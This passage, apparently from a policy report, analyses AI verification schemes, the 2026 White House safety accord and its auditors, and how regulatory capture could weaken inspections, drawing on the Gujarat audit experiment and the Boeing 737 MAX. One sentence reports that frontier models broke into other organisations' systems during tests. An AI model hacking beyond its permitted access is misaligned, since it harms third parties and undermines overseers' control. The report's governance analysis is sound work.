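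Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with President Trump, according to official records cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Brockman later signed the White House accord on AI safety. The donation does not show that he bought lenient terms, since Trump already opposed new regulation and Anthropic signed the same accord.

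### The chip bill that divided the industry

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under an arms embargo. In a letter to congressional leaders, Neuffer (2025), the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected that officials would refuse export licences by default unless the seller could certify that no American wanted the chips, so any American buyer could hold up an export indefinitely just by signalling interest. He added that the bill would cover chips for gaming consoles and exports to more than 140 additional countries.

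He also objected that companies would have to publish confidential information about prices and customers. The complaint is fair, because competitors could use both. But a treaty inspectorate could collect the same sales records privately, so the objection would not justify withholding them from inspectors.

Some of Nvidia's largest customers supported the bill. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had backed it publicly and that staff from Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate aides they supported it. Anthropic also supported it. The cloud companies had a commercial reason, because the bill would have moved them ahead of Chinese competitors in the queue for scarce chips. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, though it had long argued for export controls on security grounds.

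Congress left the bill out of that year's defence legislation. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called the omission a massive win for Nvidia. The chipmakers' resistance was less successful a year later, when congressional leaders agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the next defence bill.

A government negotiating a treaty could use these divisions. Amazon and Google design their own chips, so they could tell officials whether Nvidia was exaggerating the difficulty of a hardware check. Nvidia could do the same for their claims about data centres. But Microsoft's support for the GAIN AI Act is poor evidence that it would welcome inspectors, because the bill put most of the burden on its supplier, Nvidia.

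### A framework that only some companies could read

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. On 4 August the White House presented the system to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not plan to publish the text. It cites a person familiar with the process, who said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it.

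Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to the finished product as possible. Officials from several agencies then examine it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using tests that may be classified.

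The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Smaller developers disagree about whether this helps them. Avoiding a review could help them catch up, but customers might come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. The net effect will depend mainly on whether buyers, especially government departments, start asking for reviewed models. The framework also leaves out the Chinese models that worry US officials most, including those from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

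Critics who otherwise agree on little disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the system a "de facto licensing regime" and feared it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted a civilian agency in charge.

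The government has a good reason to keep some of the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. It has a much weaker reason to hide who must be reviewed or who gets early access to the models. Without the text, smaller companies cannot check whether their larger competitors obtained favourable terms, and a foreign government would have no reason to trust the results.

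The framework's security measures could be useful practice for a treaty. During the review, officials reportedly hold the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit access even for the developer's own staff. Treaty inspectors would need similar measures to test a model without leaking its weights.

### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump at the White House. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, while others call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

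Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
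3. An independent outside auditor who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else.

The accord creates no legal duties and contains no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. He also told reporters, according to Duball, that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they were so complex. That complexity is a reason to train more inspectors, but a company could equally cite it as a reason to refuse inspections.

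The companies probably signed partly because of public pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with a government task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each will set up its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By the end of January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese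 news report on the meeting, adds that the "key areas" the controls must monitor are not yet fully defined.

The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for deciding what counts as an adequate control. The companies will also write the standards themselves. A careful auditor could help improve those standards, but a company that wanted an easy audit could write weak standards and pass.

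These auditors will differ from treaty inspectors in more important ways. The company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the six signatories are the most obvious clients. An auditor paid equally by three of them could lose a third of that income by offending one. Wei and colleagues had already warned that AI auditors might lack independence, and suggested independent funding as one remedy. Under the accord, auditors also report to the company's board, whereas treaty inspectors would report to people outside the company.

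As Mascellino describes it, the accord does not cover where chips are or how much computing a developer uses. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, did not sign. An auditor could examine a model's behaviour thoroughly without learning whether the developer was training another model in another company's data centre.

### Do voluntary checks replace inspections or prepare for them?

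The companies and their allies already disagree about what the accord is for. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it "a start", but David Sacks treated the work as finished, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If most of Congress agrees with Sacks, the companies will have prevented a stricter law by accepting a milder arrangement.

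So far, the accord has probably not displaced much, since the companies' main alternative in September was probably to have no accord. No federal inspection law was close to passing, because Trump opposed one and Congress could not agree. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that consensus was elusive and that technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete.

The risk will grow in January, when a new Congress meets just as the companies reach their last deadlines. Executives can then tell its members that auditors are already at work and ask them to wait for the results, although the results have no due date. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published before the accord, warns of ending up with "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Responsible Care, the chemical industry's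 voluntary programme, also shows that outsiders can learn little from promises that no independent body checks.

Voluntary checks build some capacity for verification. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Government staff who do this work will learn things they could not learn from company reports. Private firms are preparing too. By November the accounting firm EY was advising company boards on the accord, in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). Accountants may not be good at finding dangerous behaviour in a model, but they have long experience checking records that a client might want to hide.

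That experience would help a treaty inspectorate only if it spread beyond the companies that paid for it. An auditor that signed away its right to discuss its methods could not train inspectors. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Congress could start with a short law that requires the auditors to send their findings to a government agency and protects them from dismissal for doing so. The agency would keep trade secrets confidential.

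The companies could do much of this without a law, because they are choosing their auditors this month. They could let the auditors publish their methods and report serious problems directly to the government. They could also ask their cloud providers to give auditors the relevant chip records, so the auditors could check whether the models they had seen accounted for all the computing a developer had rented.

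## How could verification be captured, and how can capture be prevented?

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor will probably avoid the strictest one. If companies weakened a whole verification scheme this way, critics would call it regulatory capture, which means that an industry has steered rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own. People now make this accusation about almost every AI rule, so it should have to meet a standard of proof.

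### What counts as capture

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. They most want the state to help keep competitors out, because they would have to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

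Stigler also thought that one could infer a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that nearly every rule benefits somebody, so anyone looking for winners will find them. They discuss an 1892 letter in which a railway lawyer advised a railway president against trying to abolish the commission that regulated his industry, because it would gradually come to share the railways' view. The letter shows only that one lawyer expected the railways to capture the commission, though scholars have often cited it as evidence that they did.

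Carpenter and Moss would ask anyone who alleges capture to do the following:

1. Give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show it is wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Neither influence nor profit alone amounts to capture. If a cloud company persuades negotiators that opening a rack during a training run would destroy a week's work, and the negotiators let inspectors wait until the run pauses, the company has probably improved the rule. DuPont expected to gain from the Montreal Protocol, but the treaty protected the ozone layer. DuPont's later arguments against early limits on its own CFC substitutes come closer to capture.

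The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggested in the online publication ProMarket that one could infer it from the laws legislators have passed. An AI treaty could make this easier by stating its aim precisely, for example that inspectors should have a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden training run before it finishes. If negotiators later raised the computing limit tenfold after private briefings from developers, critics could ask whether the change served that aim. They would still have to rule out explanations other than capture, such as new tests showing that models of that size were harmless.

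This standard will miss some real cases, as Carpenter and Moss admit, because companies seldom write down their intentions. It is a good standard for accusations but too high for precautions, which are reasonable even when no one is under suspicion.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where a rule does less good than it should but is still better than nothing, from strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. Verification could become strongly captured fairly easily, because a government that wrongly believed its rival was complying might be in more danger than one that knew it could not tell.

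### Where an AI scheme could bend

Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out. An AI-era example would be data-centre licences that only hyperscalers can afford. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive capture", in which companies weaken rules or enforcement. An AI treaty could suffer from both. The table lists the decisions that companies would have most reason to influence.

| Decision | A choice biased towards industry | What an outsider might notice |
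|---|---|---|
| Where to set thresholds | A limit just above what the leading developers plan to use | The limit rises shortly before each new generation of models |
| Which sites to cover | Counting each building separately, so that a large campus escapes | Many new buildings just below the minimum size |
| Which tools to use | Equipment that only one company sells, or that cannot detect the banned activity | No outsider has tried to defeat the tool, or the results are secret |
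| Who employs inspectors | Each company hires its own | Inspectors who report problems lose clients |
| Who rules on secrecy claims | The company itself, or officials with no time to check | Reviewers reject almost no claims |
| Who sees the raw data | Inspectors receive only the company's summaries | Inspectors never find a problem that the company had not already reported |
| Who may revise the rules | An industry-led committee can loosen them, but tightening them requires every government's consent | Nearly all changes go in the same direction |

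Small details of a treaty's wording could matter a lot. Suppose a treaty exempts any building with fewer than 1,000 H100s. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a building with 990 could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in about 29 days. Ten such buildings, linked by fast cables, could do it in about three days.

Thresholds can also become weaker without any lobbying. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve rapidly, letting developers get much more from the same chips. If efficiency tripled every year, after two years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what used to take 9 × 10^24. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture unless companies had worked to prevent an update, but the treaty would be just as weak either way.

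Companies might also seek out lenient inspectors. Carpenter and Moss describe banks that choose their markets or legal form to fall under the least rigorous regulator. If each member country ran its own inspectorate, a cloud company could similarly build data centres where inspection was weakest. Outsiders might notice if new data centres kept appearing there, although cheap electricity could also explain it.

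Anyone looking for these signs would need information from outside the scheme. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the IAEA compares what governments declare with what its inspectors find and with other information, much of it public. Its software collects news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Krawec proposes a similar public database for AI, which researchers could build without any company's consent. It could reveal a cluster of suspiciously small buildings, but it would be much less useful for checking raw data, because Krawec expects detailed hardware lists to stay confidential.

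### What happened when companies stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on captured inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required heavily polluting factories to submit yearly audits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors could lose their licences for false reports and could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

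Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
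- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles. When the colleges took their own measurements, they found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The cluster alone would have proved little, because honest factories might clean up just enough to comply, but the colleges' measurements showed that auditors were inventing numbers. Similarly, if many AI developers declared training runs just under a treaty's limit, that alone would be weak evidence of false reporting.

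Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of that gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

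Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. It usually went easy on small violations, but when readings were more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time. Truthful inspectors would do little to restrain an AI developer if bad reports had no consequences.

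Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors. Changing how auditors are paid also cannot fix missing audits, and around 30% of factories filed none in a given year under either system.

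Two differences would make the Gujarat system harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, whereas only a handful of organisations may be competent to inspect a frontier developer, so assigning them at random would change less. Repeat checks would also be harder, because a college can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but after a training run has ended, a second team could only recount the chips. It would need a sealed copy of the original logs to recheck what the chips had been used for.

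### When the regulator depends on the company

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf, and in 2005 it gave manufacturers more authority over this work. The risks became clear after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

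The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. By 2015, the FAA was already pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing, and it found that employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing the company instead. Boeing, which had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the previous five years, settled for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement.

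According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA raised concerns about the 737 MAX inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and that the design did not change enough. Honest employees are therefore not a sufficient safeguard if their warnings reach only managers with delivery dates to meet.

The committee's staff attribute the FAA's failure to regulatory capture. That is plausible, but the evidence meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. Oversight clearly fell short of the obvious public interest in safe aircraft. Boeing's intent is harder to establish. It withheld important information, but a company can deceive a regulator without capturing it. The finding that Boeing's employees used the FAA's authority to promote the company's interests is stronger evidence. In a later survey, 56% of the FAA's certification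 staff said outside influence on the agency was affecting safety, though their opinion is not proof.

An AI inspectorate could easily become dependent in the same way. If it were short of staff, it might ask a developer's engineers to certify that the usage logs were complete. The internal teams that companies are setting up under the September accord would be obvious candidates.

An inspectorate that used company employees should approve their appointment, protect them from dismissal and require them to report concerns to it directly. Congress adopted some of these protections in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve the individuals whom manufacturers select and barred supervisors from interfering with their work. Under such rules, companies lose some control over their own staff, and colleagues may distrust the engineers who do this work.

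### Safeguards and what they cost

Pooled fees are probably the cheapest protection against capture. A levy of $10 a year on each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would raise about $200 million for inspections. The levy would be small compared with the roughly $17,500 a year that an H100 earns in constant use at $2 an hour. Companies would still have an incentive to lobby for a smaller levy, which would leave inspectors without enough money to do their work. The treaty could therefore fix a funding formula so that the budget grew with the number of chips.

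Random assignment stops a company from rewarding a lenient inspector with more work, but inspectors need time to learn how each company's systems operate. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complicated industries for this reason. Rotation also exposes the company's secrets to more people. Assignments of perhaps three years would be a reasonable compromise for inspectors who review training code. Teams that only count chips could change at every visit.

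Rechecks deter inspectors from covering up violations even if they are fairly rare. If a second team repeats a random 20% of inspections, an inspector who covers up violations at five sites has a 67% chance of having at least one of those sites rechecked. Each recheck disrupts the company further, and the second team must be independent of the first. Under a US-China treaty, it could come from a third country.

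Verification tools should have open designs, and governments should pay outsiders to attack them. This matters most for attestation that a chipmaker or cloud company runs itself. A secret design protects a scheme only until somebody leaks it, though openness may help cheats find weaknesses. Harack and colleagues recommend transparent infrastructure with secret test content, so everyone could examine the testing equipment but a developer would not know which questions its model would face.

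If inspectors had to wait a year before joining a company they had inspected, they would have less reason to please a future employer, and the public would have less reason to suspect them. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and joined a regulated company just over a year later. They consider capture plausible in that case but unproven.

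Such a rule would make recruitment harder, since AI engineers are in demand and few would give up their best career options for a government salary. The inspectorate could pay departing staff during the waiting period. Paying $500,000 each to 30 people a year would cost $15 million, which is affordable if the levy raises $200 million.

Giving small companies and civil society seats on the committees that write the rules would expose officials to other views, but these members have interests too. Stigler found that small firms often get more from politics than their market share would suggest. In 1959, the smallest American refineries received oil import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily consumption, while the largest received 3.8%. Small AI companies might similarly push for exemptions that a cheat could exploit. Campaign groups would be more likely to notice this, but they would need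 funding for technical staff and access to at least some confidential evidence.

Finally, thresholds could expire every two years unless governments renewed them, which would help keep them from becoming outdated as algorithms improve. If an expired limit simply lapsed, companies that disliked it would only have to delay the talks, whereas an automatic switch to a stricter limit would give them a reason to help governments agree on time. The disadvantage is that a developer planning a data centre that will operate for many years would not know what it could legally do there.

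### Does only the industry have the expertise?

Companies will object that independent inspectors cannot understand frontier AI, and they are partly right. Inspectors who have never managed a large training run may misread innocent irregularities in the logs, and deciding whether a piece of code counts as banned research takes expertise.

But much of the work is simpler. Inspectors can learn to count chips, read serial numbers and compare power bills with usage records without knowing how to build a frontier model. Similarly, the engineering colleges in Gujarat did not need to know how to run a textile factory to measure its chimney emissions.

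For the harder tasks, an inspectorate could hire former employees of AI companies and ask a developer's competitors to comment on its technical claims. It should also keep advice separate from decisions. An Nvidia engineer may be the best person to explain how a chip could fake its location, but officials with no stake in Nvidia should decide whether its tool is good enough.

An inspectorate made up entirely of former developers would also be vulnerable to cultural capture, which Carpenter and Moss discuss. Regulators captured in this way come to see the world as the industry does, perhaps without realising it. Inspectors who had spent their careers at companies that treat all training code as secret might sincerely think it unreasonable to ask for any. Accountants, nuclear inspectors and security researchers would be less likely to share that assumption, so inspection teams should include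 them too.

### Would rival states keep each other honest?

A treaty between rivals has a protection against capture that domestic regulation lacks, because each government has reason to check the other. If American companies persuaded their government to accept a meter that undercounted computing in American data centres, China would have a strong reason to object, and the United States would watch Chinese companies just as closely. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre whose hardware and software both sides would verify before using it to run confidential tests. Each side would look for flaws that favoured the other, so the data centre would get better scrutiny than most regulators can arrange.

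Mutual suspicion protects much less well against a weakness that suits both sides. Suppose, using invented figures, that replacing loose inspections with strict ones would raise each government's chance of catching the other cheating from 50% to 90%, and that each values this at $4 billion. The actual extra cost to each country's companies would be $3 billion, so both governments should choose strict inspections. But if companies in each country convince their own government that the extra cost is $5 billion, both governments will prefer loose inspections. The companies don't need to cooperate across borders or influence the rival government.

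Governments may also want weak checks for their own reasons. They might want to hide military work, keep the option of cheating, or announce a diplomatic success before an election. Both superpowers joined the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, although it had no routine inspections. Industry capture does not explain that choice, so an AI treaty could be fully protected from company influence and still be too weak.

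Suspicion of foreign inspectors can help companies that oppose inspection. A developer can present its resistance to a Chinese inspector as patriotic, whereas resisting a domestic auditor would make it look secretive. Its government may find that argument especially persuasive if the government also has something to hide.

Other countries would have the clearest interest in objecting to a weak bargain, because they would bear some of the risks of advanced AI without getting the extra freedom to develop it. They would need evidence, so the inspectorate could publish a yearly estimate of the largest training run a member could probably hide, without identifying any company or site. If that figure were above the treaty's limit, everyone could see that the scheme was failing, even if no one could prove who had weakened it.
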